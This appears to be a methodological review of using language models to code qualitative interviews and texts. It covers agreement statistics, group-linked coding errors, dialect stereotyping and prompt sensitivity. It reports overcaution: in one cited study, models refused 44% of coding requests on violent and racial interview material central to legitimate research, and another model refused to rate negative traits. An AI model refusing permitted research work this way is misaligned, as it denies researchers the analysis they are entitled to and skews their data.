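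Kappa was low mainly because ChatGPT-5 missed most of the codes. Hill and colleagues attribute the low score to the rarity of the codes, which is known to lower kappa. But if the codes had applied to half of the decisions, and the model had missed and over-applied them at the same rates, kappa would have been even lower, at 0.25.

An analyst who only counted ChatGPT-5's codes would also underestimate how common the topics were. The model assigned 45 codes, little more than half of the panel's 78.

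### The human analysts missed most of the codes too

Two qualitative researchers who knew nothing of the study's background coded the same transcript under the same rules. One found 28% of the panel's codes and the other 41%, with kappas of 0.25 and 0.42. Their average sensitivity of 0.34 was barely above the tools' 0.30. This small gap reflects the use of the panel's codes as the standard at least as much as it reflects the tools' ability.

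The panel wrote the codebook after reading the transcript, so its members already had particular passages in mind, while the blinded analysts had only the written rules. The panel members agreed closely before settling their differences (kappa 0.93), but the second member reviewed the first member's codes instead of coding a clean transcript. People who review finished coding tend to accept it, so 0.93 probably overstates how well two members would have agreed independently. Some of the 70% that the tools "missed" may therefore be passages that a reasonable coder could code either way.

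The tools and the analysts had the same overall kappa (0.34), but they did not necessarily make the same mistakes, because their scores on individual codes differed. On "human v AI interactions in healthcare", the tools' average kappa was 0.50 and the analysts' was 0.11. On the code for involving patients in design, the tools scored 0.02, about what chance would produce, and the analysts scored 0.15. On privacy, the tools scored 0.45 and the analysts 0.64. These figures are imprecise because each code applied to only a handful of segments.

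A comparison with one panel cannot separate a bad code from a defensible one. It would help to show experts the disputed passages without telling them whether a person or a model assigned each code. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) takes this approach, on the grounds that human consensus is not ground truth. Without such a check, it is fair to say only that the tools in the focus group comparison agreed very little with the panel, about as little as two trained outsiders did.

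### Codes that models apply well

Many studies report much better agreement, usually on codes with clear definitions. *Agreement Is Not Quality* lists several. On four benchmark datasets in 2023, GPT-3.5 agreed with human coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other. In a 2025 study, GPT-4 reached a kappa of at least 0.60 on eight of nine codes for social and historical texts. Another 2025 study found that language models labelled political social media messages better than expert coders did. In the health research review by Gierbolini-Rivera and colleagues, models including ChatGPT-4 and Llama 3.1 applied preset categories to content with kappas from about 0.7 to 0.96.

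The wording of the question can matter more than the model. Wen, Clough and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging large language models for thematic analysis*, worked with Tearfund, a Christian charity that evaluates its own aid projects. They gave GPT-4o excerpts that Tearfund's staff had already picked out of evaluation reports and asked three questions about each. Kappa was between 0.91 and 0.95 for whether the excerpt described a positive change, between 0.61 and 0.65 for which theme it belonged to, and slightly below zero for whether it contained evidence of impact. Wen and colleagues think the last question failed because the reports show impact in so many ways, which suggests that staff relied on knowledge that was not in the instructions.

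Recent work with a carefully revised codebook supports this explanation. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (September 2026), a study of how chatbots behave when a user pushes them, six language models coded 198 transcripts that were not used in the codebook's examples. Their kappas with the codebook author's labels were between 0.84 and 0.91, compared with 0.68 to 0.81 when the same models coded the same transcripts using an earlier set of rules.

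Human coders needed the revisions as much as the models did. The author and a second person at first agreed poorly on whether a chatbot had empathised with the user (kappa 0.33) or warned them (0.26). After the author ruled on disagreements and added to the definitions, kappa rose to 0.83 and 0.80. The study also explored whether a machine could write the codebook alone. It concludes that choosing categories that two readers would apply in the same way required human labels and a person to settle disputes.

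The six models' scores from 2026 are high, but the same person wrote the codebook and the reference labels. High agreement therefore shows that the models could apply one person's distinctions, which is what deductive coding requires, but not that those distinctions were good. Chatbot replies are also tidier than patient interviews, so the scores may not carry over to interview data.

Researchers disagree about whether models do better with a fixed codebook (deductive coding) or with codes of their own (inductive coding). *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) concludes from earlier work that they are more reliable with a fixed codebook. In a study it cites, GPT-4o applied a human codebook to medical education transcripts with 96% agreement and an average kappa of 0.71. When GPT-4 produced its own codes, 31% matched the human codes, another 26% were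 reasonable alternatives, and 42% were not reasonable. Gierbolini-Rivera and colleagues report instead that models perform best in inductive analysis. They cite Prescott and colleagues, who found counterparts for 71% of the human themes in the inductive output of ChatGPT-3.5 and Bard, compared with 50–58% in the deductive output.

The studies conflict partly because they compared different things. Two lists of themes can match even if the coders attached those themes to different passages. Agreement on themes is therefore easier to reach than agreement on codes, and it is not evidence that the counts are reliable.

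### Where agreement falls

The hardest test with a full set of numbers uses descriptions of rituals. In *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*, Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 567 excerpts from anthropologists' accounts of 73 cultures and asked them to identify 115 features of each ritual, such as its purpose, its length and what people did. DeepSeek V3.1 did best, with an average F1 of 0.41, even though the researchers ran it ten times and took the most common answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.39 and GPT-5 Nano, a small model, 0.37. A program that always gave the most frequent answer would have scored 0.02, so the models did recognize some of the features, but far too unreliably for their coding to be used unchecked.

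The best models had an F1 above 0.60 on features that an ethnographer usually states outright, such as whether a ritual was a funeral or whether people danced. For features that a reader has to infer, such as psychological discomfort or emotional arousal, F1 was below 0.30. Longer excerpts also lowered the scores.

One expert had coded nearly all of these features alone, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall is due to model error. For six further features, each a type of synchronised behaviour, two people coded every ritual and agreed on 89% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.57. The best model's F1 on these features was 0.54. The models did better on features where the two people agreed more (a correlation of 0.61, though over only six features). Even on synchronised singing, where human kappa was 0.92, the best F1 was 0.75. F1 and kappa are different scales, so those two numbers are only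 roughly comparable.

The human coders tended to leave features out, with a miss rate of 51% and a false alarm rate of 4%, while most of the models added features that were not there. The models' agreement with each other (kappa 0.23) was much lower than that between the two human coders, so a majority vote among several models is unlikely to correct these errors.

Over-coding also appears in ordinary news text. For *Analyzing Nurse Sentiment in a Dutch Regional Newspaper During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, van den Berkmortel, Westra and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro apply a codebook to a tenth of 317 newspaper articles in October and November 2025. The human coders settled on 138 codes, while GPT-5 assigned 181 and Gemini 183. Even if GPT-5 had found all 138 human codes, its other 43 would have been surplus, so its precision was at most 76%. Krippendorff's alpha, another agreement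 score corrected for chance, was 0.49 for GPT-5 and 0.51 for Gemini, compared with 0.70 between two people.

The Dutch researchers suspect that the models coded a topic wherever an article mentioned it, while people coded it only where it mattered to the article. That is plausible, and a codebook could include a rule about it. But ChatGPT-5 assigned far more codes than the human coders in this study and far fewer than the panel in the focus group study, so an analyst cannot adjust a model's totals by assuming they are always too high or always too low.

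Choosing the passages is harder than labelling them. Tearfund's staff had marked 162 excerpts in ten evaluation reports, and Wen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to find them in the full text. On average, 41% of the excerpts GPT-4o returned matched one the staff had marked (precision), and it found 53% of the staff's excerpts (recall). Wen and colleagues counted excerpts with the same meaning as matches, so differences in wording alone did not lower these figures.

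The low precision partly reflects how the staff coded. When a report made the same point several times, they usually coded it only once, so if GPT-4o extracted a second statement of that point, it would count as an error. When staff directly judged GPT-4o's output on two uncoded reports, they called 8 of 23 excerpts irrelevant in one and 9 of 19 in the other. That is somewhat better than 41% precision suggests, but still poor. The recall figure is more worrying in an automated run, because nobody sees the excerpts that GPT-4o misses.

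### Culture and the 30% figure

Gierbolini-Rivera and colleagues report in their abstract that agreement with human analysts often exceeded 80% for descriptive themes but fell to about 30% for culturally nuanced ones. The 30% figure comes from a single study, *Evaluating ChatGPT in Qualitative Thematic Analysis With Human Researchers* (Sakaguchi, Sakama and Watari, 2025), which compared GPT-4o with a human researcher on 30 Japanese interviews about "sacred moments" between patients and hospital staff.

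Sakaguchi and colleagues got the 30% by comparing how frequent the themes were, so it is not an accuracy rate. The human researcher did not record which interviews contained which themes, so nobody could match the two analyses interview by interview or calculate kappa. On its first three attempts, ChatGPT found "building relationships" in 26 to 28 interviews and "fate" in none. But it also found "dialogue" in only two to five, and dialogue is not an especially Japanese theme. Rare themes and culturally specific themes overlap too much in this study to separate using these figures.

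The human researcher identified fate as a theme, but ChatGPT did not find it in any of five analyses using three methods. The paper's example, "No matter how much we try, some things are determined by fate", mentions fate explicitly. Sakaguchi and colleagues point out that Japanese speakers often leave out the subject of a sentence and express rank through polite forms, so a model has to infer who did what to whom. They did not test whether this caused the omission. The human researcher had also met the interviewees, whereas ChatGPT had only the transcripts and a general instruction to analyse them.

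*Evaluation of large language models within GenAI in qualitative research* (2025), published in *Scientific Reports*, used GPT-4o to analyse a study of how the COVID-19 pandemic affected the sexual and reproductive health of girls and young women in rural western Kenya. Two investigators independently judged the output with a scoring guide. They did not dispute the sub-themes that GPT-4o raised, although they thought some were too minor to count as themes. The bigger problem was that GPT-4o was poor and inconsistent at choosing quotations that supported its points, and it cut or combined some in ways that changed their meaning.

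A list of themes can look right to people who know the setting even when the evidence for it does not hold up. The investigators concluded that GPT-4o could help identify themes and keywords, but that its analysis was not as good as that of experienced researchers. They used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, in both countries. Overall agreement with human coders cannot show whether models also make more errors for some groups of participants than for others.

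### Systems where people hear feelings

Some accurate codes leave out what mattered, as "logistical barriers" leaves out the diabetes patient's bargain with the manager. Hill and colleagues saw this repeatedly when the human analysts and the tools developed their own codes. Both noticed that participants wanted care suited to them as individuals, but the analysts wrote codes such as "personable approach" and "patients as individuals", while the tools tended to describe a flaw in the system's design. When a participant asked of the proposed app, "For fluctuating conditions, can it change like that?", the tools coded a need for flexible, adaptive programs. Only one of the two analysts gave the remark a distinct code. The tools also brought AI into passages that had little to do with it.

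Overall scores barely reflect this difference. A researcher rated how closely each coder's output matched the panel's 14 inductive codes, on a scale from 1 to 5. Average ratings ranged from 3.64 to 4.07 for both the human analysts and the tools. But on "need for human and social interaction", both analysts scored 4 and ChatGPT-5 scored 2. On the need for flexibility, all three tools scored 5 and both analysts scored 3.

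Earlier models produced similar results. *Prompts, Pearls, Imperfections* (2024) found that ChatGPT gave a plausible description of what was on the surface of an interview but missed more of the themes that called for interpretation. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research*, GPT-4o, which the researchers accessed in August 2024, usually gave each excerpt one code where people gave several. If a passage is about both a rota and a grievance, a single code has to drop one of them. (The abstract of that study seems to credit GPT-4o with a kappa of 0.84. According to the methods section, 0.84 is the agreement between the two human coders.)

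Hill and colleagues suggest that the tools lean towards systems because their training text contains so much academic and technical writing. They also note that policy documents constantly discuss their topic, AI in healthcare. Both are reasonable guesses. The tools' version may even be more useful to a team designing an app, since a developer can build "flexible programs", but it is a bad fit for a study of what illness feels like.

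Models can overstate emotion as well as miss it. In an earlier example, researchers dropped the label "quiet resignation" because it overstated a participant's feelings. The medical education study that *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* cites also found over-interpretation of tone, along with confusion between what had happened to people and what they were only imagining. A prompt that tells the model to look harder for feelings could therefore replace missed codes with unsupported ones.

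### What a better model can fix

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, tried to distinguish errors caused by the model from errors caused by ambiguity in the task. They used four education datasets with ordered categories, such as how far a teacher's reply builds on what a student said. GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on all four. The researchers had two graduate students code a sample and treated the students' error rate as a sign of how ambiguous each task was. They estimated that errors due to ambiguity differed by less than one percentage point between the two models, and so that nearly all of the improvement came from a drop in errors caused by the model.

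Part of that stability is built into the formula. If the students' error rate is *h* and the model's is *m*, the share of errors that Xu and colleagues assign to the task is

task errors = *h* × *m* / (*h* + *m*)

Suppose the students are wrong 10% of the time. The formula then gives 7.5% task errors for a model that is wrong 30% of the time and 6.7% for one that is wrong 20% of the time. The second model's error rate is ten points lower, but the formula lowers task errors by only 0.8 points, whatever the real reason for the improvement. The study's support for the claim that better models cannot help with ambiguous codes is therefore weaker than it appears. The ritual study's finding that models do worse where people disagree is more direct evidence of a limit, though it is based on six features.

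Xu and colleagues' other distinction, between errors one level out on an ordered scale and errors several levels out, is more useful in practice. Simple agreement counts both as one error, so two models with the same score can distort an analysis to very different degrees. The remedy also differs. On the dataset about teachers' replies, the students' errors were mostly one level out, and using 200 labelled examples to improve the prompt raised accuracy substantially. On a dataset about tutors' teaching moves, the students more often confused categories that were further apart, and better prompts helped very little. Xu and colleagues recommend rewriting the definitions in such cases, which requires somebody to decide what the code is supposed to mean.

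## Errors that fall unevenly across groups of people

When a model's errors fall mostly on what one group of participants says, a comparison between groups can even come out backwards.

The word "bias" can refer to two parts of this problem: prejudice, such as associating Black speakers with anger, and the statistical sense of systematic error, which pushes a result in one direction. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) uses the statistical sense, calling a model's coding biased if its errors are not random with respect to the characteristics of the people interviewed.

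Prejudice can cause systematic error. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026) describes a Black interviewee who grew up in Black communities and had few positive experiences of white people. A model's summary turned this into "hatred for white people". If a model did this regularly, a study measuring hostility between groups would overstate how much Black participants had expressed. Systematic error can also arise without prejudice. If the diabetes clinic's transcription software mishears patients with a strong accent, the model will miss codes for those patients even if it has learned no prejudiced associations.

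### A gap that does not exist

Suppose the clinic interviews 500 patients born in the country and 500 born abroad. In each group, 20% describe a clash between appointments and work, and the model correctly codes 90% of these cases as *Work*. But it also wrongly gives that code to 5% of the other locally born patients and 15% of the other foreign-born patients.

| | Born in the country | Born abroad |
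|---|---|---|
| Patients with a real clash | 100 | 100 |
| Real clashes the model finds | 90 | 90 |
| Other patients it wrongly codes | 20 of 400 | 60 of 400 |
| Share the model reports | 22% | 30% |
| Patients coded correctly | 94% | 86% |

The model codes 90% of patients correctly overall, but its codes show an eight-point gap between groups where there is none. A standard significance test gives a p-value of about 0.004, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 2.6 to 13.4 points. With 5,000 patients in each group, the interval would narrow to 6.3 to 9.7 points. More interviews only make the false result look more certain, because the interval accounts for chance in who took part but assumes that the codes are correct.

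Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, give the condition for using a model's codes as the outcome in a regression. Let *e* be the model's code minus the true code, so that a false positive counts as +1, a missed case as −1 and a correct code as 0. If *X* stands for the explanatory variables, such as country of birth, the condition is

E[*e* | *X*] = 0

In words, the error must average zero at every value of the explanatory variables. For a yes-or-no code, subtracting the true share *p* from the earlier formula for the observed share gives a group's average error, where *s* is again the share of real cases caught and *f* the false positive rate:

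average error = (1 − *p*) × *f* − *p* × (1 − *s*)

This gives +2 points for the locally born patients and +10 for those born abroad, a false gap of 8 points. To meet the condition, the model would need a false positive rate of 2.5% in both groups. It would then wrongly code ten patients in each group and miss ten, so the errors would cancel and both shares would be correct.

An analyst who only wants the difference between groups can tolerate an average error that is the same in every group, because it cancels out of the comparison. But this is hard to achieve when the true shares differ, as in the earlier example where identical error rates shrank a ten-point gap to eight. If the codes are an explanatory variable instead of the outcome, purely random errors also bias the estimate. In a simulation by Fang and colleagues where the true slope was 0.50, random error in the explanatory variable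 reduced the estimated slope from 0.49 to 0.29.

A coder whose errors fall unevenly across groups can distort an estimate more than a less accurate coder whose errors are random. Yang and Wang simulated 10,000 patient records in which a drug had a true effect of 1.0 on the log-odds of a side effect. A coder with 85% accuracy and random errors produced an estimate of 0.62. A coder with 93.6% accuracy, who mostly missed side effects among treated patients, produced 0.37, and one with 93.8% accuracy, who mostly missed them among untreated patients, produced 1.43. The danger is greatest for small groups, because a model could be wrong about every member of a minority that makes up 5% of participants and still be 95% accurate overall.

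A model can get the overall share of a category right and still get it wrong for particular groups. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three small open models label tweets. Zephyr-7B put the share of hate speech at 43.0%, which was exactly right, but only because two kinds of error happened to cancel. It missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others. These errors would not cancel in a group of users with a different true share. If 20% of a group's tweets were hateful, the same error rates would give an estimate of 33%.

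### Refugees and hosts in Bangladesh

The most thorough test on real interviews is by Ashwin and colleagues. They had transcripts of 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts in Cox's Bazar, in which parents talked about their hopes for their eldest child. The interviews were short, averaging 12.6 questions and about 14 words per answer. Trained sociologists read a subset closely, developed a codebook and coded 789 interviews by hand. The test used 19 of the codes, covering parents' aspirations, their ambitions and their ability to act on them.

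ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) and two versions of Llama 2 13B coded the same material. For each code, the prompt gave a detailed definition and four worked examples with reasoning, so careless prompting does not explain the results. The researchers compared these models with iQual, a method that trains a small, simple classifier for each code. The classifiers use standard techniques such as logistic regression and are trained only on the interviews the sociologists coded.

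Ashwin and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.909 for ChatGPT, about 0.85 for both versions of Llama 2, and 0.969 for the classifiers. ChatGPT therefore made about three times as many mistakes as the classifiers. The classifiers also had a higher F1 than any language model on 18 of the 19 codes.

The models assigned most codes too often, and overused some much more than others. Secular aspirations were about 1.2 times as common as religious ones in the sociologists' coding, but about three times as common in ChatGPT's. Anyone relying on ChatGPT would have concluded that these parents' hopes were mainly secular, when the two kinds were almost equally common.

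The researchers then tested whether each model's errors were related to participants' characteristics, including refugee status, gender, education and income. For the classifiers, they found a significant relationship on one of the 19 codes, about what chance alone would produce at the usual 5% level. For the language models, they found strong evidence of a relationship on many codes.

These errors changed the findings. In the sociologists' codes, refugees were significantly more likely than hosts to express low educational ambitions for their child. With ChatGPT's codes, the estimate was negative and not significant. ChatGPT's codes also suggested that parents were more likely to have low ambitions for sons than for daughters. The sociologists' codes showed no evidence of this, and using the classifiers to extend the coding to the whole sample produced a marginally significant effect in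 the opposite direction.

The comparison slightly favors the classifiers, because they learned from the sociologists' codes and were then tested against codes by the same sociologists. If the sociologists misread refugees more often than hosts, the classifiers would learn to do the same, and these misreadings would not count as errors in the test. The language models also coded each question and answer without seeing the rest of the interview. So did the classifiers, but they had learned from hundreds of coded interviews. A current language model could read the whole interview at once.

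In May 2025, Ashwin and colleagues published a version of their paper online in *Sociological Methods & Research*, adding Llama 3 and again concluding that coding with language models can introduce serious bias. They softened their advice slightly, from saying in the 2023 text that it is "probably preferable" to train a small classifier on expert codes to saying in the journal abstract that this "may be preferable".

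### Where uneven errors come from

Translation is one likely source of uneven errors in Cox's Bazar. Interviews took place in Bengali or Rohingya. Transcribers translated the Rohingya interviews into Bengali, and software then translated everything into English for the models. The Rohingya interviews were therefore translated twice and the Bengali ones once. If each translation loses some meaning, errors will vary with refugee status even if the model treats every English sentence alike. The study did not test this separately.

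Uneven errors probably also come from the text on which models are trained. Ashwin and colleagues point out that Rohingya refugees and their hosts are poorly represented in it, so a model has had few chances to learn what parents in these groups mean by a given phrase. Models can still code some of their answers correctly. In one of the paper's examples, a parent says that a son is "still in Noorani" and will go on to "Hafezi", two stages of religious schooling, and all three models correctly coded a religious aspiration. A word like "madrasa" makes that answer fairly easy to code, but a model needs more background knowledge when an answer has no such word.

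A code's definition can also differ from the word's everyday meaning. The sociologists defined an *ambition* as a concrete goal, such as becoming a doctor, and an *aspiration* as a value, such as living with dignity. In ordinary English, wanting a child to become a doctor is an aspiration. A model that used the everyday meaning would add many secular aspirations and far fewer religious ones. This fits ChatGPT's inflated ratio, although nobody has shown that it was the cause. *Introducing HALC* (2025) reports a similar problem in party manifestos. A model often applied the migration code to general statements about national values, diversity or border security, while human coders used a narrower definition. A comparison of parties would then exaggerate how much nationalist parties talk about migration.

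Rare codes make these errors worse. If a code truly applies to 2% of answers, a model can miss at most those 2%, but it can wrongly code any of the other 98%. Most of its errors will therefore be false positives, and they will tend to occur in answers from people who talk about related topics. At the clinic, patients with hourly jobs mention work more often than retired patients. A model that applies *Work* too freely will record false clashes mostly for hourly workers, which produces the kind of gap the clinic expected to find.

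Dialect can mislead a model about the subject of a passage. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) used two small models from 2024, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, to code interviews with 21 Black men in the Washington area who had survived violent injuries. In its worst run, the 1B model focused on features of African American English and produced themes about the use of words such as "get" and "like". The three human coders, all Black women, did not have this problem.

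The models also refused 44% of requests on average, usually because the description of violence was too graphic. Racial slurs almost always led to a refusal, even when the speaker was not using them as an insult. The models also often refused passages about race and sexual activity, although these were central topics of the study. In an automated count, a refusal can easily be mistaken for an interview in which the code did not apply. If people in one group have lived through more violence, the model will miss more of what they said. Zhu and colleagues interviewed only Black men, so they could not measure a difference between groups. The analyst should record refusals as missing data and count them for each group.

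Prejudice is hard to separate from these other causes, because groups of people do say different things. To isolate it, Subbiah and colleagues had three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B) summarise 154 American life-story interviews and list each person's core values. They then ran the same interviews again with one added sentence giving the person's race and gender, so any systematic change had to come from that sentence. With the sentence added, Llama 3.1 8B listed "hard work" more often for white men and less often for white women. All three models became less likely to list self-awareness or personal growth for Black men.

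Three psychology researchers also read eight of the interviews in full and judged the summaries. They found racial stereotypes in 21% of Llama 3.1 8B's summaries of Black interviewees and in none of its summaries of white interviewees. Eight interviewees are too few to give a firm percentage, and Subbiah and colleagues note that many of the measured shifts were small. The raters also commented that the models glossed over serious events, a failure that may matter more to interviewers. The models left out a brother's death in one case and childhood sexual abuse in another.

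### Tests on later models

Most of these models are obsolete, so the results may not hold for current ones. Few researchers would choose gpt-3.5-turbo for this work today, or a 1B model, except perhaps to keep sensitive interviews on a local computer. Ashwin and colleagues suspected in 2023 that the limitations would persist as models improved, but this was a prediction rather than a finding.

The best evidence on later models concerns dialect. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, between January and March 2026. He wrote each of 35 short texts in both Standard American English and African American English, keeping the content the same, and had the models answer yes-or-no questions about them.

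| Question about the text or its writer | African American English version, change in "yes" answers | Models with a change in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone? | −77 points | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker? | −69 points | 19 of 19 |
| Would you hire this person? | −31 points | 19 of 19 |
| Angry? | +15 points | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic? | +9 points | 18 of 19 |

For interview research, the changes in anger codes are more worrying than the larger changes in codes for "professional tone". A model could be applying a common, if unfair, definition of a professional tone as standard English. But if two texts have the same content and the model finds anger in only one, at least one of the codes is wrong. With texts like these, a study of patients' anger at clinic staff could find a fifteen-point gap between two equally angry groups. However, Törnberg's texts are short and artificial,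 and a long interview gives a model much more context than a few sentences do.

Törnberg also inserted names associated with different ethnic groups into 211 short biographies, and these had much less effect than dialect. Of 2,964 comparisons, 116 (4%) remained significant after correction for the number of tests, and most average differences were a few percentage points. On one question, every model reversed the usual prejudice and rated people with Black or Arab names as more employable than people with white names. Törnberg suggests that developers have overcorrected for this prejudice because auditors check for it most often. Replacing participants' names with numbers removes a small source of error but leaves their dialect in the transcript.

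Refusals also persist. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave usable answers to only 80% of the dialect questions, mainly because it refused to judge negative traits.

Evidence on politics is more mixed. All three models in Kotte's test, which date from 2023 and 2024, understated strong opinions. In a set of 280 tweets about abortion, 67.5% opposed it. With a neutral prompt, Zephyr-7B labelled only 27.9% as opposed, and Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B each labelled 43.9%, because they moved many opponents into the neutral category. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) compared human and machine labels of political news. On strongly partisan topics, the two sets of labels agreed on the direction of the link between an article's sentiment and its perceived ideology. On election coverage, where the partisan signal was weak, some machine labels produced a link that the human labels did not support.

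Earlier results conflict on how well models label text in languages other than English. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025), which tested models on German survey answers, cites one study in which GPT-4 labelled non-English social media posts well and another that found lower accuracy in other languages than in English. In *Introducing HALC*, an English prompt worked about equally well across languages, with some exceptions.

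*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on the other side. The researchers had 13 models and three doctoral students apply the same codebooks to classification tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts each. Recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another. The disagreements also clustered on the same texts, which suggests that many of them came from ambiguity in the texts or codebooks.

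This is good evidence that current models are not generally worse coders than careful people. But their errors could still be spread unevenly, because average agreement can be high even when the remaining disagreements all concern one group. Ambiguity may also vary between groups. If outsiders find one group's way of speaking harder to interpret, both models and human coders from outside the group will make more errors when coding it, and they may well make the same ones.

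The objection is partly right, because the accuracy figures from Cox's Bazar are out of date and nobody should quote them as an estimate of how a model performs now. But the dialect results show that group-linked errors persisted in models released in 2025, and greater accuracy alone does not remove them. The analyst has to test whether they affect a given set of interviews.

### Regressing the errors on participants' characteristics

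The check that Ashwin and colleagues used is simple. Experts code a sample of the interviews without seeing the model's codes. For each interview and each code, the analyst subtracts the expert code from the model's code to get the error *e*, and then fits a regression such as

*e* = *a* + *b*₁ × refugee + *b*₂ × female + *b*₃ × years of schooling + remainder

If the errors are unrelated to these characteristics, all the *b* coefficients should be close to zero. An F-test shows whether the coefficients, taken together, are larger than chance would explain. In the clinic example, with one variable for being born abroad, the expected result is *a* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.08.

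The coefficients are more informative than the F-test. In an ordinary linear regression, each *b* is exactly the amount by which the corresponding coefficient in the analysis would shift if the model's codes replaced the expert codes for the same interviews. The analyst can therefore compare the bias with the finding. A *b* of 0.01 matters little if refugees and hosts differ by 20 points, but it would undermine a difference of two points.

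The expert-coded sample has to include enough people from each group, so Fang and colleagues advise stratifying it by any subgroup that the analysis will compare. Even then, the check can miss a serious bias. With 100 expert-coded interviews from each of the clinic's two groups, a typical result would be a bias of 8 points with a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 16.5. An analyst looking only for significance would pass the model, although the interval includes a bias twice the size of the false gap. If the analyst tests many codes, about one in twenty will fail by chance even if the model is unbiased. If the unit is the answer rather than the interview, the standard errors also need to allow for several answers coming from the same person.

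It also helps to tabulate false positives and missed cases separately for each group. A group's average error can be zero because the two cancel, as they did in Zephyr-7B's count of hate speech, but they may not cancel in the next batch of interviews. Separate rates also help researchers choose a remedy, since false positives often require a narrower definition, while missed cases may result from refusals, bad translation or unfamiliar expressions.

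How accurate a model appears can also depend on which experts supply the reference codes. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) tested whether a model disagreed more with some groups of human annotators than with others. The study found no such difference on two datasets. On a third, the model disagreed with 38% of the labels given by Black annotators and with 23–30% of those given by other ethnic groups. For interviews with people from a particular community, at least one of the experts should know how its members speak.

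The regression can only include recorded characteristics, and few studies record dialect. Törnberg's method partly fills this gap. The analyst has a fluent speaker rewrite some real passages in another dialect without changing the content, then compares the model's codes for the two versions. This needs no expert codes, because both versions should get the same code, whatever the right code is.

If either check finds a problem, the analyst can revise the codebook and repeat the check on fresh interviews, or use the expert codes to make a statistical correction. If neither option works, people should code the interviews for that comparison themselves.

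## How the choice of model and prompt changes the findings

Before coding begins, the analyst must choose a configuration, meaning the model and its version, the prompt, the settings and the rules for the output. Several configurations are usually defensible, but they produce different codes for the same texts, and their errors can affect different groups of people. A published finding can therefore depend on a choice that few readers would question.

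### Why two reasonable configurations disagree

Passages near the boundary of a code are the most likely to be coded differently when the prompt changes. If a model gives *Work* a probability of 52% for some answer and "no code" 48%, a slightly different prompt can make "no code" the more likely result. When Nakamura and colleagues varied the prompts in their replication of 14 political science studies, most models changed their codes significantly more often on texts that the human coders had disagreed about.

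A code's name can influence a model more than its definition does. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, gave each label in three political science codebooks another label's definition. Mistral-7B, a small open model, followed the new definition for 11% of protest reports and kept to the original label for 56%. For sentences from party manifestos, the figures were 3% and 30%. The diabetes clinic's code *Staff* has a milder conflict between name and definition, because it excludes praise. Renaming it *Complaints about staff* could change the results even if the definition stayed the same.

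The examples in a prompt matter too. Adding similar, already labelled reports to the codebook raised Mistral-7B's F1 on political violence in Pakistan from 0.55 to 0.77, while randomly chosen examples lowered F1 in every comparison that Mishra and colleagues made. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports a test in which restructuring the clauses of a prompt without changing its meaning shifted the annotations by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings. Replacing words with synonyms shifted them by only 3 points, which was not significant.

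Many analysts save money by sending several texts in one request, but each text then becomes part of the context for the others. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, gave models 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, and asked whether a human or an AI had written each one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, labelled none of them as AI-written when it received them one at a time, but 13 when it received them in batches of ten.

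Different models also make different mistakes, even when they are about equally accurate. Yang and Wang compared models on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. Among those that got more than 60% right, any two gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of the questions.

Repeating a run with the same model and prompt does not reveal how much the findings depend on either. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech under 12 designs. The designs used the same definitions but varied whether the model judged the two categories together or separately, whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence. When they repeated a run with the same model and design, median agreement (kappa) was 0.91. When they changed the design but kept the model, it fell to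 0.76. Across all combinations of model and design, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%.

No simple correction would have removed this spread. Showing the models six tweets at a time raised the share labelled as hate speech for three models and lowered it for the other four. The models' stated confidence did not reliably indicate which labels would change, and asking them to state it changed some labels.

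### Four kinds of wrong conclusion

Suppose the clinic uses the model's codes to test whether patients born abroad describe more clashes between appointments and work than patients born in the country. The statistical test does not account for errors in the codes, so it can go wrong in four ways.

| Error | Statistical name | What the clinic reports |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | Type I | A difference between the groups, when there is none |
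| False negative | Type II | No difference, when there is one |
| Wrong sign | Type S | More clashes among locally born patients, when patients born abroad have more |
| Wrong size | Type M | A gap of eight points, when the true gap is four |

Whether a model's mistakes make an effect look too small or too large depends on which cases the model miscodes. In Yang and Wang's simulated drug study, described earlier, two coders had almost the same high accuracy, but one made the effect look much too small and the other made it look much too large.

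### Two published findings, coded again

Yang and Wang also recoded the texts from two published studies with eight open models and kept the data and statistical analysis the same. The first study was a randomized trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 first- and second-grade pupils in 30 American elementary schools. Trained raters had scored the children's argumentative writing, and the programme's effect on social studies essays was 0.44.

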